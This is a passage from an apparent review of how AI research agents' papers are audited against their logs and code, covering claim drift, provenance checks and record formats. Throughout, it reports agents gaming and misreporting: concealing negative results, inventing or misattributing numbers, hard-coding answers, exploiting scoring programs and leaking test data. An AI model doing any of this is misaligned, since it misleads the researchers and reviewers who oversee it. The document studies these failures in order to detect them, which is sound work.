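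The experiment's design may partly explain the failure with papers alone. The researchers describe editing code and logs to plant a leak, but not editing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, no auditor could have found the leak in it. This is still realistic, because a real leak could also leave no trace in the text. The auditor also received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Code probably matters most for detecting leakage, because it shows how the program divided the data. Detecting selection after the fact should depend more on the log of discarded experiments.

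Even with logs and code, the auditor missed about 87 of the 400 flaws and raised about 120 false alarms on the 400 clean cases. In practice, most projects may not have a given flaw. If one in ten did, the auditor would correctly flag about 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A journal would also want to check for all four flaws. If the errors were independent, about three in four entirely clean projects would be wrongly flagged at least once. The auditor can suggest where a human should look, but a venue could not reject papers based on its flags alone.

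### Newer agents

These results cover two systems from 2025, and the auditor used a model from the same year. Fei, Liu and colleagues examined newer agents with a different method in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). They gave 100 tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of an agent program and a language model, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An AI judge then searched the code, data, logs and report of each of the 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure.

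| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identified a serious flaw and reported the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |
| The report overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| The report described a method that the code did not implement | 72.1% |
| The agent used circular validation or a shortcut | 69.0% |
| The agent replaced the required metric with another | 68.1% |

The last row resembles The AI Scientist's substitutions, so that problem seems to persist. But the study did not repeat the earlier experiments, so its rates can't show whether newer agents are better or worse. The judge found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, which suggests that each kind was defined broadly. On 50 runs that human experts also labeled, about 85% of the judge's findings matched theirs, but Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each kind of failure.

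Invented results were much rarer with the strongest models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs with Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Claims without support in the run occurred at nearly the same rate in all eight combinations.

Some of these failures are visible only in the files. One agent had to search for the best way to modify an error-correcting code for quantum computers. Its program contained a working search, but by default it skipped this and returned an answer stored in advance. Other failures are visible in the paper itself. An agent reported in its abstract that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4% at forecasting a building's energy use, but in the review section of the same report it called this finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had barely learned anything.

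No leakage appeared in the 2025 runs, but that may not hold for newer agents. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that agents tamper with evaluation code or leak held-out data when they can. None of these newer studies repeats the test with reversed scores, so they don't show whether current systems would still choose the experiment with the worst validation score because of its test score.

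### Two case studies of open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents write two papers, then used the logs to find out why reviewers had rejected both. One paper was about whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

| Cause of failure | What the logs showed |
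|---|---|
| Poor judgment about the standard for publishable research | The agents rejected ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They answered criticism with caveats and narrower claims |
| Little backtracking | One dropped six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, with over 100 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both spent less than half of their budget for model use |
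| Instruction drift | One never used its paid credit for an outside review, and both exceeded the page limit |

The logs affect how to interpret the papers' negative results. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent's paper concluded that no useful signal existed inside the model, but its log shows that the agent had stopped looking early. The logs also contain five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five, so none reached the final papers.

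However, the expert reviewers could tell that the papers were bad without the logs, and so could a reviewing agent that saw only the finished PDF. The agent wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially what the human expert said. Readers can see an unjustified conclusion in a paper that describes its experiments honestly, but the automated auditor needed the logs to find hidden choices of data or results.

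The finding that these agents hid no experiments seems to conflict with the 78% rate of overclaiming and concealment in the larger study, which also included Opus 4.8. The results probably differ partly because the studies used different definitions. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments and data, while the larger study also counted overclaiming, which could include concluding too much from a few failed tests. The case studies also cover only two questions.

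Reading logs involves judgment too. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or committed to an idea too early. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which could influence what they notice. As a check, they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. Most of the failures recurred. The new agent also budgeted poorly, but instead of leaving money unspent, as happened in the first setup, it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

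### Should venues require logs?

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require complete logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Reviewers currently concentrate on the manuscript. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tells them to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. *FARS* (2026), a report on an automated research system, says that reviewers who compared claims with the code, logs and raw outputs found numbers they couldn't trace, references that didn't exist, and code that didn't match the paper.

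A log attached to each submission would still omit the projects that nobody submitted. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four attempts at autonomous research. Three failed, and one led to a paper at the conference Agents4Science 2025. The project released the material from all four attempts, but a rule requiring logs with submitted papers would have covered only the successful one.

The main difficulty is checking the logs. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews in 2026. Few reviewers could also read a log of hundreds of experiments, so venues would need automated auditors and people to check the flaws those auditors report. Audits can also be wrong. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a case in which organizers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result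 was incorrect, because their reproduction had compared running times in different units. It also reports that auditing agents sometimes copied numbers from a paper when missing materials prevented them from reproducing the result.

Publishing logs can expose private information. Kirgis and colleagues withheld the detailed logs of one case because the human researchers' paper was not yet public. In one of their runs, the agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Venues could address both problems by removing passwords and tokens from the logs, then showing them to reviewers in confidence.

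Forgery is harder to prevent. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the leaks they had planted, and a dishonest author could edit a log to remove evidence of a leak. A log is stronger evidence if the software that runs the experiments writes it and neither the agent nor the author can change it.

Occasional checks may not change behavior either. Liu, Wang and colleagues model authors who choose between exploratory work and work designed to pass review, and reviewers who choose between careful and superficial assessment. In their numerical example, authors do better with work designed to pass review once more than 25% of assessments are superficial. If all ordinary reviewing is superficial, careful audits must cover more than 75% of assessments before exploratory work becomes the better choice. These numbers are not estimates for any real conference, but they show why a small audit program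 could fail. Access to logs might help by making careful assessment easier.

Conferences have begun to try related checks. ICML, a third major machine-learning conference, had an Open Reproductions initiative in 2026 that tested whether published results could be reproduced, and it led authors to confirm problems and correct papers. Requiring the log of the search that produced the results would be a different check. In another project, agents examined training logs that authors supplied instead of repeating the training, which saves computing time but relies on the authors' records. Liu, Wang and colleagues propose staged trials of a more extensive system, in which AI agents would prepare a file of evidence on each paper and human experts would settle disputes.

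## XCIENTIST and ScientistCrew: checking claims against run records

An auditor with access to the logs still has to find the record behind each sentence of a paper and decide whether it supports the sentence. Three research systems from 2026 include this step in their own work, and their developers published audits that show how well it works.

The first, XCIENTIST, takes a project from a literature review to a written report. A separate checking program must approve the files from each stage before the next one starts. Wang, Li and colleagues built it to prevent claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim presented as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it (*Externalizing Research Synthesis and Validation in AI Scientists through a Research Harness*, 2026).

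### Where a claim can lose its support

| Relation | What has to match | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source to idea | the cited work and the reason given for the design | the cited papers do not say what the proposal attributes to them |
| Idea to code | the proposed design and the program that ran | a planned add-on to an existing model becomes a separate model |
| Experiment to claim | the results and the conclusion | a low final error becomes evidence of stable training |

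The auditor checks only the relations that a claim's wording requires. For example, the first relation does not apply to "Version 5 had an error of 1.556" because that claim is not about the literature. The auditor gives the claim a verdict for each relation that does apply: supported if the auditor can verify every necessary link, drifted if at least one link demonstrably fails, and unverifiable if the evidence needed to decide is missing.

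The last two are easy to confuse, and the June 2026 version of the paper did not clearly separate them. It illustrated claim drift with three runs of The AI Scientist v2. In one, the system proposed an add-on for established traffic-forecasting models but wrote a new standalone forecaster, which is a mismatch. The saved results also covered only one variant and one seed, which is a gap in the evidence because nobody could tell from them whether the proposed mechanism worked. A later version keeps the examples but adds that missing evidence alone does not establish drift.

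Plans are supposed to change when a test fails. A revised design misleads nobody, and so does not count as drift, if the record shows the change and the report claims only what the final version supports. It becomes drift if the report still credits the result to the abandoned idea. The audit therefore leaves out hypotheses, plans and withdrawn claims, and compares each remaining claim with the version of the design it describes.

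### Five versions of a traffic forecaster

XCIENTIST's own traffic project began with a departure much like The AI Scientist's. The project started from Graph WaveNet, which forecasts traffic at road sensors up to an hour ahead. The model's diffusion operation spreads information between sensors along the road network. The agent was supposed to keep this model and add a side branch that corrects its output.

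| Version | Main change | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | none | 1.588 |
| 1 | attention between sensors replaces diffusion | 1.723 |
| 2 | diffusion returns, and attention only corrects it | 1.677 |
| 3 | the correction centers on what diffusion leaves unexplained | 1.574 |
| 4 | a filter removes diffusion's contribution from the branch's input | 1.644 |
| 5 | a scaling step on the branch's output replaces the filter | 1.556 |

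Version 1 replaced diffusion, the operation it was meant to extend, and did worse than the original. Version 2 restored diffusion. Wang and colleagues keep Version 1's score in the design history but do not count it as evidence about extending Graph WaveNet.

The filter in version 4 was meant to stop the branch from repeating information that diffusion already captured. The language model that rated ideas during the search gave this design its highest score, but the error rose from 1.574 to 1.644. The agent then removed only the filter, and the error changed by just 0.0019, or about 0.1%.

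Version 5 lets the branch propose any correction a and then decides how much of it to keep:

α = ⟨a, e⟩ / (⟨a, a⟩ + λ)

The model adds αa, a scaled version of the proposal a, to its prediction path. The term e is the part of the model's internal state that diffusion does not explain, ⟨a, e⟩ measures how closely the proposal lines up with e, and λ is a constant that keeps the division stable. A proposal unrelated to e gets an α near zero and has almost no effect. Removing this scaling step raised the error by 0.0042 and, in a test that hid 40% of the input in blocks, worsened the model's degradation score from 1.060 to 1.101.

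The final model's average error is 2% below Graph WaveNet's. The June paper presents this as a repair in which the agent diagnosed a useless filter and replaced it with something better, but the removal tests do not support most of that account. Without its scaling step, version 5 would have an error of about 1.560, still lower than any earlier version's. The step therefore explains about a twentieth of the improvement from version 4 to version 5, and the filter explains almost none of the increase in error from version 3 to version 4. Other changes between versions, such as the shorter training in version 5, or ordinary variation between runs must account for the rest.

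It is also hard to say that the scaling step works and the filter did not. Their effects on the ordinary forecasts differ by 0.0023, and the traffic scores have no reported spread across seeds. The test with hidden data is better evidence for the scaling step, because coping with missing data was one of the project's aims.

Readers can make these comparisons only because the record includes version 4 and both removal tests. A log of improvements alone would show 1.574 followed directly by 1.556, and the scaling step would look like the obvious cause.

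### A gain that belongs to the whole system

In a second project, XCIENTIST redesigned a memory system for language-model agents, which stores notes from long conversations and retrieves the relevant ones when a question arrives. The final design keeps the original notes unchanged, tags them when it stores them, and gives the model a small bundle of evidence with fixed places for different kinds of notes.

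The answers' F1 score (here a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) was 0.391, up from 0.306 for the existing system, A-Mem. Average tokens per question fell by 64%, from 2,844 to 1,017. Both systems answered the same questions with the same language model, so the comparison is fair for the systems as wholes. The 0.391 may be slightly too high, because it is the best score among twelve versions tested on those questions. Version 3.2 had already reached 0.388 with fewer tokens.

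The design has four named components, and the code can switch each one off, but matched results under the final evaluation were not available for every component. The June paper nevertheless said that the design supported "a compact causal claim". The later version limits its conclusion to the complete system and says that a switch in the code does not establish what a component contributes.

Some of the four components may not help. In another run on the same problem, XCIENTIST reviewed its earlier component tests and found weak or negative value in extra evidence ranking, a separate index, and a step for handling duplicate and conflicting notes. These closely resemble three of the four components. Such tests can undervalue parts that substitute for each other, but a paper's claim that the gain came from the new evidence ranking, which gives the design its name, would be a guess.

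A third project, on neural networks that solve heat equations, included a flawed component test. The design combined a coarse model of the overall solution with others that filled in fine detail. An early report called the coarse model essential because disabling it caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. But the test had only skipped training the coarse model, and its untrained output still went into the final answer. That output could ruin the answer even if the coarse model were unnecessary. The audit marked the claim as drifted, and human reviewers agreed.

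The final version of that design had the best average rank of eight methods across three benchmarks, and the lowest error on two of them. On the third, XCIENTIST's error was 0.151, more than twenty times an existing method's 0.007. Average rank doesn't reflect the size of that gap, because fifth place counts the same however far behind it is. Wang and colleagues claim an improvement only on the other two benchmarks.

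### Adding mismatches to missing records

Wang and colleagues audited XCIENTIST and three other research systems, The AI Scientist v2, EvoScientist and InternAgent-1.5, on the same three tasks. A language model extracted the main claims each system had accepted, searched the saved files for evidence, and gave a verdict with quotations. A report that only repeated a claim did not count as evidence for it. Ordinary code checked that the quotations existed and recalculated the numbers.

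For each task and relation, the audit calculates a rate:

claim drift rate = (D + U) / N

N is the number of claims that require the relation, D the number that drifted, and U the number that are unverifiable. The drift rate includes U because a system could otherwise lower its rate by deleting its logs. But the combined rate doesn't distinguish wrong claims from missing records. If one system makes 100 claims, of which 20 are demonstrably wrong, and another makes 100 claims with no known errors but has lost the files for 20, both have a drift rate of 20%. D/N and U/N are therefore more useful separately, and Wang and colleagues also report them that way.

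XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%. Overall, 7.2% of its records were unverifiable, compared with 41.8% to 58.6% for the other three systems. A record is one claim paired with one relation, so a claim can produce several. An auditor could therefore check a much larger share of XCIENTIST's records, but the other systems' unverifiable claims were not necessarily false.

Some of the missing evidence existed but was not in the auditor's files. Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, with web access, reassess all 198 initially unverifiable records, and they kept the unresolved ones in the totals. A web search can find a cited paper but is unlikely to recover a local run file.

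Human reviewers then checked 20 selected records and could look beyond the files that the automated audit had used. They kept 14 labels. They changed five of the ten unverifiable records to supported after finding the relevant run files. They also changed one drifted record to supported because they read a sentence citing several studies as general motivation, whereas the automated audit had read it as a specific claim about each study.

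All six corrections favored the other three systems, and none of the five XCIENTIST records changed. The sample was small and not random, so it can't give an error rate for the audit, but it suggests the automated comparison was too harsh on the other three systems. Wang and colleagues did not use the corrections to recalculate the published rates.

Each confirmed mismatch counts as one drifted record, but the mismatches vary widely in importance. The AI Scientist v2 reported that a technique called loss balancing slightly helped on one heat problem and hurt on two others. Its saved results showed the reverse, apparently because it had confused the runs with and without the technique. An XCIENTIST report gave a range of improvements as 1.06–1.75% when it should have been 1.05–1.76%, which, unlike the first mismatch, would not mislead readers.

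A more basic weakness of the comparison is that XCIENTIST's developers defined the relations, assembled the evidence and audited their own system. XCIENTIST also produces the kind of linked files the audit checks for, while the other systems' files had to pass through adapters. An independent team might have searched harder for the other systems' evidence or found more problems with XCIENTIST's.

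Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differ in number and ambition. InternAgent-1.5 received a "supported" verdict for saying it could not separate the effect of one component from seed noise. Admitting this is good practice, but counting it as a supported claim means a system can lower its rate by making cautious claims. A fairer test would give every system the same experiments and the same questions to answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audit does not show which parts of XCIENTIST made a difference, or how much its results would vary between runs.

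### ScientistOne's four checks

The second system, ScientistOne, comes from Google. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared the system with four open-source research systems on five computing problems, such as placing language models on processors or finding the cheapest route for data between clouds. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote three papers per problem, for a total of 75.

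The audit applies four checks to each paper:

- Score verification reruns the submitted code and compares the result with the score in the paper.
- The specification check looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the scoring program. Five language-model judges vote.
- Reference verification looks up every entry in the bibliography.
- Method-code alignment asks language-model judges whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code implements.

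For the first check, the paper's score has to fall within a tolerance of

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|),

where s̄ is the mean of five evaluations and σ their standard deviation. The tolerance widens for tasks with noisy scores.

| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke task rules | References that do not exist | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
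| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

(The first column omits one problem whose score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

Some of these differences have simple explanations. ScientistOne takes its references from a scholarly database, so it has little chance to invent them, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote many from the language model's memory. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that writes the paper gets no information about how the final program works, and it often makes up an algorithm to fit the experiment's description. The AI Scientist's ten violations mostly result from how Meng and colleagues adapted it. Their starter code imported the scoring program, and the agent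 copied the import and used the program to tune its solutions. Meng and colleagues advise leaving The AI Scientist out of comparisons on the second and fourth checks.

Of 22 confirmed score errors, 13 used the right metric but gave a value that the code did not reproduce. Nine of those were off by less than 5%, which variation between runs could explain, but the errors consistently made the paper's result look better, as the winner's curse would produce.

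ScientistOne's count of zero rule violations is not fully reliable. On a task about arranging tables of data, one of its programs rearranged values between columns, which raised the score without solving the problem as intended. Only one of the five judges noticed, so the paper passed. Two judges flagged a DeepScientist program that did the same thing, and it also passed. Meng and colleagues disclose both cases. They confirmed violations by hand but did not measure how many the judges missed.

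Score verification can't catch these exploits, because the scores are reproducible. Longer searches seem to find more of them. When Meng and colleagues let ScientistOne evaluate up to four versions of each solution on the table task, their auditor flagged almost none of the solutions for gaming the metric. With eight versions it flagged about half, and with twenty about 70%. They ran each setting once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

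The one ScientistOne paper that failed the alignment check described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was an ordinary routing program that never called a language model. In *Science One Framework*, a blog post about the same work, Meng and Pfister (2026) use that phrase as an example of how baseline systems exaggerated their methods. The paper on ScientistOne reports this as ScientistOne's own failure, so the post misattributes the example.

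### Real numbers from the wrong run

As it writes, ScientistOne also tags each number with a pointer to a line in the experimental log. A program then checks whether the number matches that line, and the share that match is the claim provenance rate. Across ScientistOne's 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched (98.1%). Most of the twelve failures were mistakes by the program, which had treated hardware specifications and mathematical subscripts as results. Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the twelve.

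This is a good result for a system that writes its own papers, but the check is lenient. It accepts any difference of up to 5%, while the total gain in XCIENTIST's traffic project was 2%. A paper would therefore pass even if it reported the old model's error, 1.588, as the new model's.

A number in a paper can also match a recorded value that belongs to a different result. *Beyond fabrication* examined 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by agents and found that 47 were real values from the agents' files, taken from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. After weighting to represent all the claims in the benchmark, the share of such misattributed values was 81%. In one example, a paper gave 0.045 as a method's error, but the number was the standard deviation of a different ablation run. In another, the score credited to the proposed method came from the baseline.

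The AI Scientist v2 made this mistake in four of its seven failed score checks. It selects its final program early in the search, then runs ablations, and the component that writes the paper receives the results of every stage. In one paper, the final program scored 22.79 but the text reported 25.39, which was the score of an ablation. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. However, one of the four papers reported a score 4.7% lower than its program's actual score, so at least some of these errors may come from mixing up runs.

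A long search log makes this problem worse because when hundreds of scores fall in a narrow range, almost any plausible number will be close to one of them. To catch the error, a checker has to compare the candidate, metric and statistic as well as the value.

ScientistOne's four checks on finished papers do not test whether a conclusion follows from the results, although its developers list conclusions as a type of claim that needs evidence and the system looks for exaggerations as it writes. A paper could pass all four checks and still give the wrong reason for a real gain.

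### Correct numbers, wider claims

The third system, ScientistCrew, writes a paper from the code and results of a finished study. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) divides the work among 30 agents and uses ordinary code to check what each one passes on. Every number in the text has a short program that recalculates it from the raw results. One agent compiles a claim ledger, which lists each claim the paper may make, with its evidence, its scope and how strongly the data support it. Another agent, the claim auditor, compares the finished sentences with the ledger.

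Two people then checked five papers by hand. ScientistCrew had written two of them and a single Claude Code agent the other three.

| | ScientistCrew, 2 papers | Single agent, 3 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers checked | 260 | 358 |
| Wrong numbers | 0 | 1 |
| Claim sentences checked | 86 | 93 |
| Claims wider than the study | 3 | 2 |

The only wrong number among the 618 was a p-value that the results did not reproduce. The reviewers also found one citation that only partly supported its sentence, and no faulty references.

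Most of the remaining errors were overstated claims. One ScientistCrew abstract began with the claim that label noise (wrong labels in the training data) makes linear classifiers less accurate. The single agent, writing up the same experiments, made the claim about "simple classifiers". Both papers tested only one linear classifier, logistic regression. Another paper stated that a score "does not improve", which was true on average but false for one setting in its own table. These sentences turn a narrower result into a general claim, much like describing a local design revision as a general improvement in a search report.

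ScientistCrew's claim auditor had passed a similar sentence, that wrong labels "can cost a linear classifier accuracy", after linking it to a ledger entry about logistic regression and confirming that the data supported the entry. When Nguyen and Bagci gave the same auditor the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence. The ledger recorded the study's findings but not the limits of the evidence, so a link to a true entry made the broader wording look safe.

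In an earlier test, the same auditor had caught every planted exaggeration, including a nonsignificant result called significant and a description of a comparison that nobody had run. Replacing "logistic regression" with "linear classifiers" is a subtler change.

Nguyen and Bagci responded by adding the study's limits to the ledger. The ledger now pairs each broader term a writer might use with what the study tested. Code rejects a sentence that uses such a term unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limit, or names what was tested. A claim about "all" settings or "every" setting also needs a count of the settings where it holds.

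On the same five papers, the revised auditor caught four of the five overreaching sentences, up from three. It also flagged 21 of the 173 sentences the reviewers had accepted, down from 24. The revised auditor caught only one more overreaching sentence, and Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the reviewers' labels. They say the result shows the direction of the effect, not its size. The rules also can't catch a broad term that isn't listed.

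The hand audit doesn't show that ScientistCrew writes more accurate papers than a single agent. On the two studies that both systems wrote up, each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, though ScientistCrew used about ninety times as many output tokens. By default, ScientistCrew's papers include a statement that the system recalculated every number and checked every reference. The reviewers found almost no errors in the numbers or references of either system's papers, so the statement gives readers little information about the errors they are most likely to meet.

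The reviewers disagreed about only one claim, which credited one part of a design with the result of an ablation that had changed several parts at once. Nguyen and Bagci left it out of the totals. The new rules would not necessarily catch this error, because a list of untested methods and settings does not cover whether a claim names the right cause.

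## Two record formats: research artifacts with dead ends and claim-linked traces

XCIENTIST, ScientistOne and ScientistCrew each link claims to runs in their own format, so anyone comparing such systems has to convert their files first. Two proposals from 2026 define formats that any research agent could use. One format packages a project for later agents to build on, and the other logs a project while it runs.

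### Four folders in place of a paper

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose the Agent-Native Research Artifact, a set of linked text files that would replace the paper as the main record of a project. They argue that papers leave out failed attempts and many details needed to repeat the work. In PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing machine-learning papers, they count only 45.4% of the 8,921 expert-written requirements as fully specified in the papers.

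| Folder | Contents |
|---|---|
| logic | the problem, the claims, the planned experiments, and practical rules learned along the way |
| src | code, settings and software versions |
| trace | a tree of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction |
| evidence | exact results and raw output |

Each claim has a statement, a status, a result that would refute it, and a pointer to an experiment. The experiment's entry describes the test and the expected direction of the result, while the exact numbers appear only in the evidence folder. A project can therefore withhold that folder from an agent checking the work, so the agent can't copy the published numbers.

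The main fields of a dead end are the hypothesis, how it failed, and the lesson. Liu and colleagues kept their own project in this format, and they print one of its dead ends. Agents were doing badly on questions about failed approaches, and the hypothesis was that removing surplus code from the artifact would raise their accuracy to about 80%. They cut the code folder by about two-thirds, but accuracy stayed at 57.5%. The recorded lesson is that these questions are even more sensitive to surplus text than expected, but the result is equally consistent with surplus text never having been the problem. All three fields share one label, "ai-suggested", although the first two record what happened and the third is an interpretation.

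Linked files do make some errors easy to find. The paper attributes the 24,008 agent runs in its cost analysis to RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, but the project's entry for that analysis lists 228 tasks. So the finding that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the cost probably applies to a much broader set of tasks than RE-Bench.

A program called the Live Research Manager builds an artifact during a project by sorting the conversation between researcher and agent into events at the end of each session. For older work, a compiler builds one from the paper, the code and any other files. The compiler must include at least one dead end, even if the paper reports none. It is instructed to look among ablations and rejected alternatives and not to invent results, but an ablation is not necessarily an approach that anyone tried and abandoned.

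### What later agents gained

Liu and colleagues tested agents on 450 questions about 30 projects. Agents given the artifact answered 93.7% correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the paper and any available code.

| Where the answer was | Questions | Artifact | Paper and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a published paper | 230 | 96.7% | 89.8% |
| In a write-up of a RE-Bench solution | 70 | 92.1% | 51.4% |
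| In details that papers often omit | 115 | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| In records of failed approaches | 35 | 81.4% | 15.7% |

The first row is the fairest test of the format, and it shows a 7-point advantage for the artifact. The last two rows mostly measure the effect of extra content, because the compiler had the experts' checklists for the PaperBench papers and the logs of earlier agents on RE-Bench, and the other agents had neither. The project lists the claim that records of failure are its most valuable content as "supported", and a gap of less than 10 points in the last row would have refuted it. A gap that small was unlikely, because the other agents had no record of the failures.

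In a second experiment, agents tried to reproduce the results of 15 papers. The artifact raised their success rate, which gave harder tasks more weight, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Agents did better with the artifact on eight papers, worse on two and about the same on five. If neither format were better, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about one time in nine.

The compiler's access to the checklists matters here too. The grading requirements appear to come from the same source, so some of the gain may reflect advance knowledge of what the grader would look for. The artifact agents also worked without the trace folder, so this experiment does not test the value of recording dead ends.

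### When the recorded path helps and when it holds an agent back

The third experiment does test it. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the same solution to a RE-Bench task and had eight hours and $50 to improve it. One had a paper-style summary and the code, while the other had the full artifact, including what earlier agents had tried. The researchers removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the starting solution, so neither agent could copy a better answer.

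The agent with the artifact made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. In one of these, the agents had to repair a language model whose table of word representations had been scrambled. The agent with the summary tried to recover the table's original order 19 minutes in, gave up, and tried again more than five hours later. The agent with the artifact, which listed this approach as a dead end, never tried it.

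The artifact's rules were sometimes useful but inaccurate. In another task, the agents wrote a program that used an older language model to solve 165 programming problems. According to one rule, a library of handwritten solutions "outperforms prompt engineering", but the attempt behind that rule had scored 9.7%, below the starting program's 12.7%. Another put the limit for prompting at 5 to 10%, based on attempts that generated one answer per problem, but the agent with the summary reached 24% by prompting.

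The artifact agent followed the advice in the record, wrote a library, and solved 78 problems in four and a half hours. The other agent had the same idea much later and solved 68. But both libraries contained answers to the test problems themselves, so the advice raised the score without providing a better method, and neither library would help with a new problem.

The artifact agent finished behind the agent with the summary on two tasks. In the first, the agents had to speed up a calculation over 100 million numbers on a graphics processor. The artifact agent used methods named in the record and got its first score after 11 minutes, while the other agent took 37. But the other agent then noticed that each number would fit in 8 bits instead of 32, which helped cut memory traffic by about three-quarters. The artifact agent considered 8-bit storage once but never tried it. It kept refining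 the recommended design and treated the best earlier score as a limit.

In the second task, language modeling, the artifact agent built one alternative design after another from the recorded list, but none beat the simple one. The other agent spent all eight hours tuning a single design.

With the older Sonnet 4.5, the artifact agent scored better on both tasks, 0.27 against 0.64 and 0.73 against 1.03 (lower is better). Liu and colleagues suggest that a record helps most when an agent could not find better ideas by itself. This is plausible, but most, and perhaps all, of these comparisons are between single runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

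They also propose labeling each dead end with the model that reached it. A dead end, like a retained change, is a local result, because an approach that failed for one agent with one budget may work for a stronger agent.

### One vocabulary for different kinds of search

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a log format called a claim-aware trace profile. Ordinary monitoring software records each call to a language model or tool. It can reconstruct the order of events but does not by itself link a sentence in the agent's paper to the experiment behind it. The profile adds records for the objects a reader would want to inspect.

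| Record | What it stores | Example from the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | one version of a program, dataset, draft or claim | C's code |
| Operator | a step that makes new individuals from earlier ones | the edit that turned the baseline into C |
| Fitness record | one evaluator's result for one individual | 80.2% |
| Archive event | an addition to a selected set, or a removal | C becomes the incumbent |
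| Steering command | an instruction from a person or another outside source | none |

Two further records identify the run and the agent, person or instrument that wrote each entry. Software can trace a candidate's ancestry by following the operators backward.

The same records cover searches of different shapes. In linear refinement, each operator has one parent and the archive contains only the incumbent. In a tree search, several operators can start from the same parent. In an evolving population, an operator can combine two parents, and the archive contains all the survivors. Autoresearch's five-column log has no field for parents, so it works only for linear refinement. If an agent rewrites its own instructions, each version of the agent also becomes an individual, and later operators are recorded with the version that was running.

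A claim in a manuscript is also an individual, with links to its evidence. Each link can specify the field the writer used, the value found there, and the comparison made. A checker then adds a verdict, such as "supported" or "contradicted". In one of the paper's examples, a draft gives a result as 87.4, but the checker finds 84.7 in the linked metrics of run 7. If someone later disproves a claim that had passed, the log keeps the old verdict and adds the new one.

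The profile is only a proposal. Yin and colleagues list tests it should pass, such as whether reviewers find unsupported claims faster with it, but they have not run them. They say the profile complements the Agent-Native Research Artifact, since a project could compile the final package from the running log.

### How ConflictGuide identifies each candidate

*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that already keeps a log with some of these properties. Its agent search measures two competing qualities of a model as well as the model's main score. For an image compressor, these are the size of the compressed file and how well it preserves fine detail. A controller that the agent can't modify runs every candidate and writes the log.

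The ledger identifies each file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. Each entry links the hash of the candidate's code to that of its parent's code, the measurements, the decision, and a manifest that fixes the evaluator. Candidates that crashed, ran out of memory or timed out get entries too.

If someone changes the evaluation data halfway through a search, the entries before and after the change will have different manifests, so a reader will know not to compare their scores directly. In Li's dashcam study, the code ignored some of the settings that the log recorded. Hashes would have shown which results came from the faulty code once someone had found the bug, but they would not have revealed the bug itself.

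Matching hashes don't show that a gain is real. While the hashes stay the same, ConflictGuide can save time by reusing the incumbent's old score, even if that score was due to luck.

The agent writes each proposal in a new session, and its only memory of earlier ones is the history that the controller supplies from the ledger. If the full history is too long, the controller includes every kept candidate but only some of the rejected ones, such as recent or high-scoring attempts. Suppose a search has kept 15 candidates and rejected 85. If the history includes all 15 kept candidates but only 15 of the rejected ones, the success rate would appear to be 50% instead of 15%.

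Xu and colleagues tested whether measuring the competing properties helps by comparing agents that saw these measurements with agents that saw only the main score. The controller saves the exact text it gives the agent before each proposal. Without this record, a reader could not tell whether an agent that repeated a failed idea had ignored the earlier result or had never seen it.

### Records for candidates A, B and C

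The first three candidates of the invented log could have the following records. The changes, reasons and hashes are invented too.

| Field | A (failed) | B (regressed) | C (retained, within noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
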